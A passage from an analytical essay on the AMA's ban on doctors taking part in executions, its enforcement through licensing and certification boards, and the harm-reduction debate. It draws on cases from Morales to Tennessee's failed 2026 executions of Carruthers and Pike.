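A state whose law mentions the AMA's code may still be unable to enforce it against an execution doctor. Ohio's board could revoke a licence for breaking the code, but only "to the extent permitted by law", and another Ohio statute provides for prison doctors to be present at executions. Alper thought the board probably could not punish a doctor for attending.

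According to Alper, a board can discipline an execution doctor only if state law lets it punish violations of the AMA's code, the state has no safe-harbour law, and the state's death-penalty statute does not provide for doctors to take part. Only seven states came close to meeting the first condition, and nearly all of those failed the third, because the death-penalty laws of all but two states contemplated some role for a doctor. Alper concludes that the vast majority of boards, and possibly all, have no legal power to act.

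The last obstacle is greater than the wording of the statutes suggests, because courts have treated a requirement that a doctor be present as permission for the doctor to help. A law that requires a doctor to attend does not obviously authorise that doctor to choose the dose or put a tube into the prisoner's groin, so a board could in principle allow attendance and punish the rest. North Carolina's board tried to do roughly that.

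### How legislatures protected execution doctors

Some legislatures protected execution doctors before a court had ruled on the question. In 1994, as Illinois prepared to execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy, opponents asked the state's medical board to discipline any doctor willing to take part. The legislature responded with one of the first safe-harbour laws, which other states copied. The complaint left the opponents worse off, because before the law passed the board could at least have considered punishing a doctor.

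A safe-harbour law removes one ground on which a licensing board can discipline people, but leaves its general powers in place. North Carolina's covers any help that a licensed health worker gives with an execution, so it would protect a pharmacist who supplied the drugs as well as a doctor who injected them. The board could not treat the help itself as misconduct, but it might still be able to discipline a doctor who arrived drunk, depending on how a court read the law.

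By 2009, at least eight states had taken a different approach and declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine. Under that definition, executions fall outside a medical board's authority. These laws also protect prison staff without medical training, who might otherwise face penalties for doing a doctor's or nurse's work. The AMA agrees that killing a prisoner is not medicine, but concludes that doctors should therefore not take part.

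Such a declaration may not be enough by itself, because North Carolina's board could punish unethical conduct outside a doctor's practice. Hudson's dissent relied on that power. This may be why the state now has both kinds of protection. In addition to the safe-harbour section, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 1* excludes "any assistance whatsoever" with an execution from the legal definition of medical practice.

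Secrecy laws protect doctors by keeping their names from anyone who might complain. In Illinois, records that would identify an executioner were confidential, and nobody could obtain them or use them as evidence before any court, tribunal or board. A licensing board that wanted to investigate therefore could not have used the state's records to prove who was present.

Campaigners gave legislators some reason to see the requests to punish execution doctors as political. In 2009 an anti-death-penalty organisation founded by Sister Helen Prejean began asking every state's medical board to declare it unethical for doctors to take part in executions. Its stated aim was to make it impossible for states to carry them out. The AMA had always said that its rule took no side on capital punishment, but that became harder to believe once opponents of the death penalty were openly using the rule to stop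 executions. A legislature that wanted executions to continue could reasonably conclude that it had to protect the doctors.

### Has any board ever punished a doctor for this?

Alper reported in 2009 that no medical board in the United States had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection. His source was Atul Gawande's 2006 article, but the North Carolina ruling gives no sign that anything had changed by 2009. No later case is widely known. One could have gone unnoticed, because boards often close complaints without publicity and states hide the doctors' names, but a revoked licence would probably have made national news.

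A new complaint would still face the same obstacles. Tennessee's governor paused executions in October 2026 after a prisoner survived two lethal injections (Bacallao and Inskeep, 2026, *Tennessee governor pauses executions after Christa Pike survives 2 lethal injections*). The state's medical board had adopted the AMA's code by 2009, which could support a complaint, but the exception for conflicts with state law would give a doctor an obvious defence.

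### The anaesthesiology board's rule

The strongest professional penalty still available comes from a private body, the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies anaesthetists. In 2010 it adopted the AMA's position on doctors taking part in executions and warned that anyone who did so could lose their certification. Like the AMA, it said it took no position on the death penalty itself.

Missouri had announced in 2008 that an anaesthetist had joined its execution team. Alper names another anaesthetist, Mark Dershwitz, who had advised states on their execution drugs and regularly testified for them as an expert. The AMA's definition of participation includes technical advice, so the new rule could affect an anaesthetist who never attended an execution.

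The rule avoids most of the problems that stopped North Carolina's medical board. No legislature created the anaesthesiology board, so Brady's argument about the created and the creator does not apply, and safe-harbour laws mainly target state licensing bodies.

The board does not appear to have publicly revoked anyone's certificate under the rule. It faces the same secrecy laws as everyone else and cannot make a prison hand over names. The rule also covers only anaesthetists, so a state can hire a surgeon or an emergency doctor to find a vein, although neither has an anaesthetist's training in judging whether a prisoner is unconscious. The rule may still have had an effect. North Carolina's board never punished anyone either, but its threat left the prison without a doctor.

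Critics object that a certifying body should judge only competence. A certificate is evidence to hospitals and patients that a doctor knows how to give an anaesthetic safely, and helping at an execution does not change that. If the certifying body withdraws the certificate, it misleads hospitals about the doctor's skill in order to punish a lawful act that many doctors consider defensible. Critics add that this comes close to taking away the doctor's living, and that a certifying body lacks the public accountability of a licensing board.

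The usual reply is that certification has never been only about skill. Specialty boards also expect honesty and a licence in good standing, and they can remove a skilled doctor for cheating in an examination. But cheating casts doubt on whether patients can trust the doctor, and nobody has shown that execution doctors treat their other patients any worse. A better defence is that certification is voluntary and private, so anaesthetists are entitled to decide what their own certificate stands for. This defence is weaker because hospitals often treat the certificate as compulsory, which is also why the threat of losing it is effective.

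## Have the bans kept doctors away, or stopped executions?

Most American doctors stay away from executions, as the medical bans require, and on a few occasions their refusal to take part has stopped one. But it did not prevent the surge in executions that began in 2025. Some executions have probably gone worse because less competent people were left to carry them out, though this is hard to prove.

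### What doctors said they would do

The best evidence on willingness comes from the two surveys Robeznieks cited, both by the physician Neil Farber and colleagues. For *Physicians' Attitudes About Involvement in Lethal Injection for Capital Punishment* (2000), they sent questionnaires to 1,000 randomly chosen American doctors, and 482 replied. They asked whether it was acceptable for a doctor to do each of eight things the AMA forbids. Four in five respondents accepted at least one, and a third accepted all eight. Approval was highest, at 74 percent, for determining when the prisoner had died, and lowest for injecting the drugs.

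Farber and colleagues next asked doctors what they would do themselves. For *Physicians' Willingness to Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection for Capital Punishment* (2001), they again wrote to 1,000 doctors, and 413 replied. Of those, 41 percent said they would perform at least one forbidden act, and 25 percent said five or more. Doctors who supported the death penalty or felt a duty to society were willing to do more.

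The 41 percent includes doctors who would determine death but do nothing more. More than half the sample never replied, and doctors with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Even if every doctor who didn't reply would have refused, about 17 percent of the sample would have been willing to do something the AMA forbids.

The survey provides little evidence about whether the ban itself changed anyone's mind. Only about a dozen respondents knew of any guidelines, too few to compare with the rest. Nearly all the others must have had reasons other than the AMA's rule for being willing or unwilling to take part. No comparable national survey seems to have followed, so it is unclear whether the publicity of 2006 and the anaesthesiology board's threat of 2010 made doctors less willing.

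In 2006, a federal judge ordered Missouri to use an anaesthetist in its executions after Alan Doerhoff, the surgeon who had supervised them, testified that he was dyslexic, sometimes mixed up numbers, and had been giving less anaesthetic than the state's procedure called for. The prison department wrote to 298 anaesthetists in Missouri and southern Illinois, and none agreed to take part. An appeals court lifted the requirement the next year.

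Two in five doctors in Farber's survey said they would help, but Missouri's offer drew 298 refusals. This may be partly because the groups differed, since Farber's sample covered all kinds of doctors and the anaesthetists' professional society had publicly opposed involvement that year. But doctors also risked nothing by answering a survey, while those who accepted Missouri's offer risked lawsuits, press attention and the disapproval of colleagues. The surveys therefore probably overstate how many doctors would have taken part.

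### How some doctors came to take part

Atul Gawande's *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006) describes how execution doctors were recruited. It is also the source of the story about the doctor who agreed only to watch a heart monitor. Gawande interviewed four doctors and a nurse who had together helped with at least 45 executions. None of them was a zealot for the death penalty, and most said they had gradually become involved.

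The doctor with the heart monitor was a respected physician in a small town, and one of his patients was the warden of the local prison. During an appointment, the warden complained that the prison clinic was short of staff, and the doctor agreed to see prisoners there occasionally. A year or two later, the warden asked the doctor to help with executions and promised him that he would not have to give the injection. By then, refusing would have meant turning down a patient and colleague over a task that looked minor.

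Carlo Musso, an emergency doctor in Georgia, was the only one of the four doctors to let Gawande use his name. He compared a condemned prisoner to a patient with a terminal disease, and thought a doctor should not abandon either. The AMA's argument that doctors are healers does little to rebut this view, because Musso also believed he was acting as a doctor should. Gawande sympathised with some of the people he interviewed but concluded that the law should bar doctors and nurses from executions.

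These five people had helped with executions equal in number to about 4 percent of all those in the United States since 1976. A state needs very few doctors, and it can use the same ones for years. If one American doctor in a thousand were willing to take part, that would be several hundred people, far more than all the states together could employ. A ban can therefore persuade almost all doctors to refuse and still leave every prison able to find one who will take part.

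### The Morales case

California did run out of willing people in February 2006, when it was due to execute Michael Morales for a 1981 murder. Gawande recounts that the dispute began with execution logs suggesting that six of the last eight prisoners put to death in California were still breathing when the team gave the paralysing drug, so the anaesthetic might not have worked. The federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, told the state that it could either use only an anaesthetic or have an anaesthetist confirm that Morales was unconscious before the team gave the other drugs.

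The AMA, the California Medical Association and the American Society of Anesthesiologists all objected, but within two days prison officials found two anaesthetists willing to observe an execution despite the ban. The court let them stay anonymous.

An appeals court specified that the doctors would have to give Morales more drugs themselves if he woke up or appeared to be in pain. They considered this unethical and withdrew just before the execution was due to begin. The prison then proposed using a single large dose of anaesthetic that evening, and Fogel agreed, provided that a licensed medical professional injected it. The prison could not find one and called off the execution.

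California has not executed anyone since, but the anaesthetists' refusal explains only the first part of that period. In December 2006 Fogel found that the state's whole procedure, as practised, was unconstitutional. The execution team had little training, and the prison had once disciplined a former team leader for smuggling illegal drugs. Years of litigation over new procedures followed, and Governor Gavin Newsom halted executions in 2019. According to Miller and Mesa's *Map of States With Most Executions as Death Row Pastor Depicts TX* (2026), Newsom announced plans on 5 November 2026 to commute more than 500 death sentences, though the state's Supreme Court must approve about 70 percent of them.

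The refusal mattered so much because a judge had made medical help a condition of going ahead. North Carolina paused executions in 2007 for a similar reason, since its procedure promised a doctor's supervision. The US Supreme Court made such conditions much rarer in 2008, when it upheld Kentucky's method of execution. Kentucky barred doctors from any role except certifying death, and relied on a phlebotomist (a technician who draws blood) and an emergency medical technician to place the intravenous lines. After that ruling, a state could still use a procedure the court had accepted even if every doctor refused to take part.

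### Executions have risen again

The United States executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009, and 19 of them were in Florida (Lotz, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026). Florida carried out its 20th execution of 2026 on 19 November, a state record (Death Penalty Information Center, *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year*, 2026).

The country had carried out 24 executions in 2026 by the start of September. Miller and Mesa report 153 from 2022 through 19 November 2026. The previous four years had 18, 24, 25 and 47, which leaves about 39 for 2026, and Florida carried out just over half of those. The recent surge is mainly in Florida, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida’s Outlier Status* (2026) noted in August that executions in the rest of the country were falling.

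The record since 1980 also makes it hard to credit the ban with reducing executions. No state executed anyone that year, when the AMA passed its resolution. The annual number then climbed to 98 in 1999, fell to 11 in 2021 and rose again, while the AMA's position barely changed. Politics and juries are better explanations. Robin Maher, head of the Death Penalty Information Center, told Lotz that the 2025 increase reflected pressure from the Trump administration and some state officials' willingness to go along with it. But courts imposed fewer than 25 new death sentences in 2025, down from well over 100 a year in the early 2000s.

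There might have been more executions without the ban. Florida's record makes that less likely, at least for a state with a determined governor. Its standard method is still a three-drug injection, the method that most needs an anaesthetist's skills, yet the state carried out two executions within hours of each other in July 2026.

### Replacing the doctor

Prisons short of doctors have mostly hired other people with some medical training, such as paramedics, emergency medical technicians, phlebotomists and nurses, over whom the AMA has no authority. Many of them place ordinary IV lines more often than most doctors do, so they can replace a doctor well when the prisoner has good veins. They are poor substitutes when the prisoner needs a central line or someone has to judge whether an anaesthetic has taken effect.

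States have also adopted methods that don't require access to a vein. Alabama tried to execute Kenneth Smith by injection in November 2022 and gave up when the team could not place the intravenous lines. In January 2024 it killed him in the first execution by nitrogen gas, which he breathed through a mask in place of oxygen. Alabama has used the method repeatedly since, and Louisiana used it in March 2025. South Carolina executed three men by firing squad in 2025, and Idaho made the firing squad its main method from July 2026.

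The new methods have not removed doctors altogether. After South Carolina's marksmen shot Brad Sigmon in March 2025, a doctor examined him and declared him dead. The AMA also forbids doctors from declaring death at an execution, but the state could recruit someone to do this far more easily than to place a central line, since it takes a minute or two and almost any doctor can do it.

### The drug makers' refusal

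Drug companies' refusal to supply drugs for executions has hindered states at least as much as doctors' refusal to take part, and people often confuse the two. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic in the standard three-drug method, stopped producing it in 2011. It had planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. The European Union restricted exports of such drugs later that year, and in 2016 Pfizer blocked sales of its remaining products for executions.

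Governors have halted executions in four of the 27 states that have the death penalty, according to NPR's *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics* (2026). Some gave moral reasons and others practical ones, such as companies' refusal to sell the drugs. Ohio's governor has repeatedly postponed executions for lack of drugs, and the state has not carried one out since 2018. The AMA's code doesn't bind drug companies, and their refusals had more to do with European law and their reputations, so those pauses are not evidence that the medical ban works.

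The companies' refusal had more effect than the doctors' because there were so few companies. When Hospira stopped production, every state that relied on its drug had to find another at the same time. Several switched to a different anaesthetic, pentobarbital, and when its manufacturer objected, they bought it from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order. Doctors would need to refuse almost unanimously, in every state, for as long as prisons kept asking, to have the same effect.

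### Tennessee's two failed executions in 2026

The ban may have had more effect on how well states carry out executions. On 21 May 2026, Tennessee tried to execute Tony Carruthers, who says he is innocent, for his part in three murders in 1994. Staff quickly placed a working line in a vein, according to the prison department's account in the Tennessee Governor's Office's *Gov. Lee Grants Temporary Reprieve for Tony Von Carruthers* (2026). They could not place the backup line that state procedure requires, so they tried a central line, which also failed. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that the attempts lasted more than an hour and that his lawyers said the team punctured him more than a dozen times. Governor Bill Lee then postponed the execution for a year.

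The doctor who attempted the central line was Mark Fowler, a contractor for the prison system. He had last placed one in about 2013, when he worked in an emergency room, and estimated that he had placed a dozen or more in his career. No hospital currently authorised him to perform procedures. According to NPR, he said in an October 2025 deposition that he had not known central lines might be among his execution duties.

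That deposition came seven months before the attempt, so the state had time to look for a doctor with more recent practice. If it looked and everyone refused, the ban probably contributed to what happened to Carruthers, but if it never looked, the prison department is mainly at fault.

In July more than 40 doctors and nurses wrote to Governor Lee, asking him to pause executions and remove health workers from the procedure. They argued that, because of the rules of medical ethics, the state can recruit only people "willing to set aside their professional ethics", and that bad results were predictable. John Greer, a retired blood specialist, made a more convincing point about skill. He said that placing a central line safely takes regular practice, and that he could not imagine anyone who did it routinely helping with an execution.

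Nine Republican legislators also wanted a pause. Lee refused, saying that the prison department had done exactly what it should.

Tennessee failed again on 30 September, when it tried to execute Christa Pike for a 1995 murder. *Witnessing the Failed Execution of Christa Pike* (Sweeney, 2026), a reporter's eyewitness account, says her lawyers had warned that small veins and a blood disorder would make the injection painful and ineffective, and had asked the state's Supreme Court to let her be hanged instead. The team gave Pike two doses of pentobarbital, and she survived. *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that she is the first person in the modern era of the American death penalty to receive lethal injection drugs and live.

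Fowler was again the doctor. Fox News' *Christa Pike’s execution doctor says misplaced IV sent lethal drugs into her* (2026) summarises his interview with New York Magazine. He said a badly placed line had sent the drug into the tissue of Pike's arms instead of her bloodstream, and admitted the team should have stopped when she complained of severe pain in her arm. After about 45 minutes the warden called him in, and he found her alive and gasping. He suggested waiting a little longer. About half an hour later he judged she was in a coma, officials stopped the execution, and he called for oxygen and an ambulance. Pike spent days in hospital before returning to prison.

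Greer's argument fits the Carruthers case better than the Pike case. An out-of-practice doctor failed at a difficult procedure on Carruthers, and the anaesthetists and surgeons who do that procedure every week are the people most likely to refuse. In Pike's case, other staff placed the line, according to Fowler. Checking whether a line has slipped out of a vein is ordinary work for nurses and paramedics. The nurses' own ban may have narrowed the choice of staff, but the failure to stop when a prisoner complained of pain looks more like poor supervision.

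Being publicly named did not make Fowler stop. Carruthers's lawyers named him in a federal lawsuit within hours of the May attempt, and he still took part in September. Hothur Rao, the Georgia doctor who gave up monitoring executions because of harassment, also had no moral objection to the work, so publicity evidently affects people differently. Fowler told NPR a week before Pike's execution that "the doctor does not participate in the execution" and only declares the person dead. That was not true of the attempt on Carruthers, and the AMA also counts determining death as participation. LADbible's *Doctor who oversaw Christa Pike's botched execution breaks silence as he explains* (2026) reports that Fowler supports the death penalty and does not believe he has broken his oath.

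### The reviews and the complaint

Lee halted lethal injections for the rest of 2026 after Pike survived, cancelling one scheduled execution. He had rejected the same request from doctors that summer, so the failed execution seems to have persuaded him, rather than the medical profession's objection. If the ban helped to cause the failure, it stopped executions in Tennessee for a while, but only after two people had suffered badly.

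The prison commissioner, Frank Strada, resigned on 3 October. Lee hired Ed Stanton, a former federal prosecutor, to find out whether staff had followed the procedure and how well it works (Bacallao 2026, *Tennessee again taps former U.S. Attorney to review execution protocol*). Stanton had investigated Tennessee's lethal injections in 2022, after the state failed to test its drugs properly, and the department wrote the current procedure in response to his findings.

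Stanton's second review was still under way in late November. Sweeney (2026) reported in *Defense attorneys raise concerns about second Stanton investigation into Tennessee's lethal injection program* that he had not contacted the lawyers for death-row prisoners, who had spent nearly two years challenging the new procedure in court and had gathered thousands of pages of evidence. The lawyers feared another round of recommendations that the department would ignore.

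In July, Carruthers's sister, Tonya Hervey, filed a complaint against the doctor with the Tennessee Department of Health. The family believes Carruthers is partly paralysed from a stroke, according to Loller (2026) in *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics*. The state does not appear to have announced a decision. The complaint is an unusually good test of Tennessee's version of the AMA's code because the doctor's name is public. But he could rely on the exception for conflicts with state law, since the execution procedure called for him to attempt a central line.

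Tennessee may respond to the failures by turning to a method that requires less medical skill. Akers reports in *Lee ‘highly disappointed’ in botched execution; Blackburn calls for electric chair* that Marsha Blackburn, now the governor-elect, called for the electric chair after the attempt to execute Pike. Tennessee last used it in 2020.

Public opinion could also turn against executions, but there is little evidence of that so far. Miller and Mesa report a Gallup poll, taken after the attempt on Pike, in which 49 percent of Americans supported the death penalty for murder, down from 52 percent a year earlier. That three-point drop could easily be noise. A Pew survey had put support at 66 percent in July, so measured support depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

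### Why the ban's effect is so hard to measure

Researchers can't test whether the ban makes lethal injections go worse by comparing injections before and after it, because the ban came before the first lethal injection.

Comparing methods doesn't help much either. In *Gruesome Spectacles* (2014), the political scientist Austin Sarat counted about 7 percent of lethal injections up to 2010 as botched, against about 2 percent of electrocutions. The higher rate for injection fits the theory that there is a shortage of skilled staff, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that anyone would find it difficult to locate a vein in a prisoner who is ageing or used to inject drugs.

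Executions with a skilled doctor are hard to compare with those without one because secrecy laws hide most of the necessary information. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes states becoming more secretive, with officials making false statements and prisons keeping reporters from watching. Even complete records could be misleading. Prisons often call on the doctor only after the other staff have failed, so executions in which a doctor did a lot would look worse than the rest, however skilled the doctor was.

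Individual refusals are much easier to trace. Court records show that anaesthetists' withdrawal kept Morales from being executed on the date the state had set, and that 298 other anaesthetists refused Missouri's request. In Tennessee, lawsuits have made public the doctor's name, his experience and much of what he did. It would help to know how many other doctors the state asked before it chose Fowler, and what reasons they gave for refusing.

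## Does a ban make the forbidden act worse?

Some doctors who oppose the death penalty also oppose the ban on helping with executions. They argue that the state will kill the prisoner either way, so a rule that keeps skilled people out mostly ensures that less skilled people carry out the execution. This is the best argument against the ban, and it is probably right about some executions. But a doctor who makes an execution gentler may also make executions easier for the state to defend and repeat.

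### The case for letting doctors help

Kenneth Baum, the doctor and lawyer who objected to the pursuit of execution doctors, also defended them at length on moral grounds in *To Comfort Always* (2002). He argued that a prisoner whose appeals have run out is, for all practical purposes, a terminally ill patient. When doctors can't cure a patient, they still relieve the pain, and medical ethics lets them do so even when the drugs may bring death sooner, provided that death is not the aim. In Baum's view, the state causes the prisoner's death much as a disease causes a patient's, and the doctor can only change how much it hurts. A doctor can choose drugs that suit the prisoner's health, find a vein without repeated stabbing, and make sure the prisoner does not wake up paralysed.

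Baum attached a condition, which critics sometimes overlook. The prisoner could refuse the doctor's help, and no doctor would have to give it.

David Waisel, an anaesthetist at Children's Hospital Boston, argued in *Physician Participation in Capital Punishment* (2007) that lethal injections go wrong because of faulty intravenous lines and poor monitoring, whatever drugs the state chooses. California's procedure called for five grams of anaesthetic, ten times what a large man needs before surgery. If that dose reaches the bloodstream, the prisoner should be unconscious and stop breathing within about a minute. A prisoner who is still breathing after that has probably not received the full dose. Someone has to notice this before the team gives the paralysing drug, which stops the prisoner's breathing anyway.

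Waisel's examples include an Ohio execution in 2006. The team struggled to place one intravenous line and went ahead without the backup line that the prison's procedure apparently required. The prisoner seemed to fall asleep, then raised his head and said over and over, "it don't work". The team placed a new line but connected the drugs to the failed one by mistake. BioEdge's *US doctor backs participation in executions* quotes Waisel as saying that the AMA's policy "increases the chances of a botched execution".

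In April 2017, when Arkansas was hurrying to execute prisoners before one of its drugs expired, Sandeep Jauhar, a cardiologist who opposes capital punishment, made this argument in a newspaper article, *Why It's O.K. for Doctors to Participate in Executions*. He focused more on what the ban achieves than on what doctors owe the condemned. According to extracts in BioEdge's *Should American doctors participate in executions?*, he thought the AMA's position was principled but impractical. He argued that it would not end the death penalty and that, if it affected states at all, it would push them back towards the electric chair and the firing squad.

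### Is the prisoner a patient?

The usual reply to Baum is that a condemned prisoner, unlike a dying patient, has not agreed to treatment. Boehnlein (2013), in *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?*, points out that the prisoner cannot refuse the needle or the drugs and is not being treated for any condition. Boehnlein argues that assisted suicide, which some doctors accept, is therefore no precedent for lethal injection.

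The law professor Paul Litton has a good answer to the argument that doctors should be banned from taking part in executions because prisoners don't consent to them. Cancer patients don't choose to have cancer, but they do choose how a doctor treats it. Similarly, a prisoner facing execution could still choose whether a doctor checks the anaesthetic, if the state offered that choice. In *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment* (2013), Litton concludes that the lack of consent is a reason to ask the prisoner, and does not justify a ban that applies whatever the prisoner wants.

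Other critics say that the prisoner is not a patient. Joel Zivot, the anaesthetist who later refused to compare execution methods for Missouri, argued in *The absence of cruelty is not the presence of humanness* (2012) that a doctor's professional duty to relieve suffering exists only towards patients. The ethicist Arthur Caplan said much the same, according to Medical Xpress' *Doctors and medical ethicist discuss whether doctors should participate in capital punishment* (2007). He added that medical care in prisons is so poor that an execution is a rather late point for doctors to start claiming a duty of mercy.

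If Zivot and Caplan are right, doctors have no duty to help, but helping could still be permissible. Litton points out that doctors already use their skills on people for somebody else's benefit. In medical research, they take biopsies and spinal fluid from volunteers who gain nothing from the procedure, because the results may help future patients.

Baum's comparison of a condemned prisoner to a patient with a tumour is also weak because an execution, unlike a tumour's growth, sometimes stops when the doctor withdraws. California did not execute Michael Morales on the night it had chosen because two anaesthetists withdrew and the prison could find nobody to replace them. Baum can treat the death as inevitable only where the state can carry out the execution without the doctor, which it usually can.

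### Would a doctor do it better?

The evidence for Waisel's empirical claim is decent on one point and poor on the rest. Baum lists 16 lethal injections that went wrong between 1985 and 2000, and the most common problem was finding or keeping a vein. In 1992, Arkansas staff spent more than fifty minutes trying to find a vein in Rickey Ray Rector and finally cut into him to reach one. In Texas, Randy Woolls had to help the team find a vein. Someone who places difficult intravenous lines every week would very likely have spared these men some pain.

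But Baum blames poorly trained technicians for these failures, even though his list includes Charles Walker, whose intravenous line was inserted by doctors. Baum attributes Walker's slow death to a kinked tube and a badly positioned line. A doctor was also present at Oklahoma's botched execution of Clayton Lockett in 2014. Public Citizen (2014) describes Lockett writhing and gasping while a doctor stood by to check whether he had lost consciousness. So a medical degree is not enough to prevent a botched execution. Waisel could fairly reply that the ban deters doctors with the right skills and leaves states with those who lack them, as may have happened in Tennessee.

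The possible benefit is also smaller than the worst cases suggest. If about 7 percent of lethal injections go visibly wrong, as Austin Sarat's count found, a doctor who never made a mistake would spare roughly one prisoner in fourteen from a botched execution. The true figure may be higher, because a prisoner who is awake but paralysed looks peaceful and would not appear in Sarat's count.

Whether a ban makes the forbidden act worse is very hard to investigate. The editors of the journal PLoS Medicine, in *Lethal Injection Is Not Humane* (2007), said there was no ethical way to establish whether a method of killing unwilling people is humane. Zivot goes further and calls the claim that doctors reduce cruelty unverifiable. This seems right about what a paralysed prisoner feels, but too strong about fifty minutes of failed attempts to insert a needle, which anyone in the room can see.

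Bonchek (2007), in *Lethal Injection*, also blames the ban for the drugs, arguing that states were left with an outdated method because doctors would not help them find a better one. This may be partly right, although the method was originally devised by a doctor, whom Litton identifies as Jay Chapman, an Oklahoma physician.

Jauhar's prediction has partly come true. States have brought back the firing squad and started using nitrogen, but the drug companies' refusal to sell to prisons was probably a bigger cause than the doctors' refusal to attend. It is also unclear whether the alternatives are crueller. Russell Bucklew asked for gas and Christa Pike for hanging, because both expected an injection to be worse. The older methods can also require doctors. In Utah, a doctor has to mark an X over the prisoner's heart for the firing squad, according to BMJ's *The prisoner's dilemma* (2021).

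### Does a doctor's presence help executions continue?

Syringes, drips and a doctor make an execution look like medical care. Caplan argued that some of the respect people have for medicine passes to the execution. Baum found this troubling but called it a problem with the death penalty, for which doctors are not responsible. But if the punishment is unjust, a doctor who takes part is responsible for making it look decent.

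Nobody seems to have measured whether voters who learn that a doctor attended an execution become more willing to support the next one. Litton concedes that few people may change their minds, but he argues that someone can be complicit in an act without causing it. In criminal law, someone who encourages a robber shares the blame even if the robbery would have happened anyway. This argument may show that the doctor shares the guilt, but it doesn't show that keeping doctors away would reduce the number of executions.

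The evidence from the courts is better. North Carolina's promise of medical monitoring satisfied a federal judge in 2006, and Illinois wanted trained staff partly to fend off prisoners' lawsuits. States evidently believe that medical help makes an execution easier to defend in court, which has sometimes been true.

William Lanier and Keith Berge, two anaesthetists who answered Waisel in the same journal, wanted states to replace the anaesthetic drugs with staff and equipment that nobody could mistake for medical care. Caplan suggested training executioners properly. Waisel objected that doctors would have to do the training, which the AMA also forbids.

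### Have patients lost trust in doctors?

The AMA also argues that patients will stop trusting a profession that kills for the state. Orin Guidry, as president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, worried that surgical patients would associate the operating room with the death chamber. The worry is reasonable, but almost no evidence supports it.

Baum said in 2002 that no empirical evidence supported the claim that taking part in executions erodes trust in doctors, and noted that doctors had helped with executions for centuries without any visible loss of trust. A California appeals court had said much the same in 1998, when it rejected a lawsuit by doctors over the licences of colleagues who took part in executions. Baum compared the doctor to a priest, who can attend an execution without making anyone trust the church less, but the comparison is imperfect because priests don't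 insert the needle.

The closest survey data are about assisted dying. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments* reports two studies that asked Swedish doctors how legalising it, or deliberately hastening the deaths of patients close to death, would affect their own trust in healthcare. About 61 percent said their trust would fall, 12 percent said it would rise, and the rest expected no change. The researchers assumed that these predictions partly reflect whether a doctor approves of the practice. The respondents were also doctors predicting their own reactions, so their answers are weak evidence of how patients would react. *Same same but different*, an article on German medical rules, found no clear evidence that permitting assisted dying lowers trust in the profession.

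Litton argues that when newspapers report that a doctor helped at an execution, they usually also report that the medical associations condemn it, so readers can dismiss that doctor as a rare exception. If so, the ban may be protecting trust, and we couldn't infer from the lack of harm since 1980 what would happen without it. Baum can point to the centuries before the ban, but nobody surveyed patients then. The trust argument could still be true, but it is a weak basis for punishing anyone.

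### Two positions in between

Most people on both sides try to keep the ethics of the doctor's role separate from the ethics of the death penalty. Litton thinks this is impossible. If justice requires some executions, a doctor who makes them less painful and more acceptable to the public is doing something good, and the case for a ban is very weak. If executions are unjust, a doctor who helps becomes complicit in a wrong and needs a strong reason for helping.

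Preventing severe pain might be such a reason. Litton compares a doctor at an execution to a gynaecologist whose patient wants surgery before her marriage so that she will appear to be a virgin. The operation supports a custom that discriminates against women, but the patient's family could kill her if the gynaecologist refuses, so operating may be right. A doctor who thinks executions are wrong likewise has to weigh how wrong they are against how much pain taking part would prevent.

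Litton still wants the AMA to keep both its ban and its neutrality. He argues that the AMA has no special knowledge of criminal justice, and that its simple rule protects patients' trust even if some individual doctors are right to break it. But he thinks licensing boards should not discipline doctors who take part to reduce suffering, because a reasonable person could decide that this is permissible.

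In *Rethinking the Ethics of Physician Participation in Lethal Injection Execution* (2011), Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby argue that the question is too uncertain for heavy penalties. They say doctors should decide for themselves whether to take part, and professional bodies should not "flatly destroy the careers" of those who do. Associations such as the AMA may still censure or expel these doctors, according to Medical Xpress' *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned, ethicists argue* (2011). Nelson and Ashby object to the anaesthesiology board's threat to withdraw certification, because a doctor who loses it may be unable to earn a living.

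Matching the penalty to the strength of the moral case is sensible, but in practice it would leave execution doctors with very little to fear, since most American doctors don't belong to the AMA and could not be expelled from it. Nelson and Ashby also mention as a possible model the assisted-suicide laws in Oregon and Washington, which forbid medical organisations to punish doctors who take part. A similar law for executions would remove even the penalties Nelson and Ashby would allow.

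### Three tests, and one execution

Waisel and Jauhar both rely on a harm-reduction argument, which justifies taking part in something bad on the grounds that it will then do less damage. Some AI researchers defend their jobs in the same way. The argument works only if three things are true:

1. The act will happen anyway, even if the careful person refuses.
2. The careful person really does reduce the harm.
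3. Taking part does not make the act easier to continue.

Missouri executed Russell Bucklew, who had veins in poor condition and tumours that he feared would choke him. The law professor Deborah Denno wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019 that the state had argued it could deal with his illness by using experienced medical staff, including a certified anaesthetist to place the intravenous line.

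The execution would probably have gone ahead without the anaesthetist. Bucklew lost mainly because he had too little evidence about gas, and Missouri could have asked a paramedic or nurse to place the line. But the vote was close, and nearly a third of the decision dealt with medical details, so the promise of an anaesthetist may have made a difference.

An anaesthetist would also have been more likely than a paramedic to get a line into damaged veins at the first attempt. It is less clear whether that would have helped with Bucklew's tumours. He worried that the team had not been told enough about his condition, and a well-placed line would not have stopped a tumour from bleeding.

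The argument is weaker if taking part made the execution easier to carry out. Missouri used the anaesthetist's promised presence to persuade the courts that Bucklew would not suffer too much. Agreeing to help therefore gave the state an argument for going ahead, whatever the anaesthetist intended.

Zivot refused to compare gas with injection. Missouri was going to execute Bucklew by one method or the other, so if gas really was gentler, the comparison could have spared him a great deal of pain. It would also have made Missouri's case harder to win, although in the long run it might have helped states design executions by gas. On these tests, making the comparison would have been easier to justify than placing the line, yet the AMA considers both unethical.

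## Why did psychologists permit what doctors' associations forbade?

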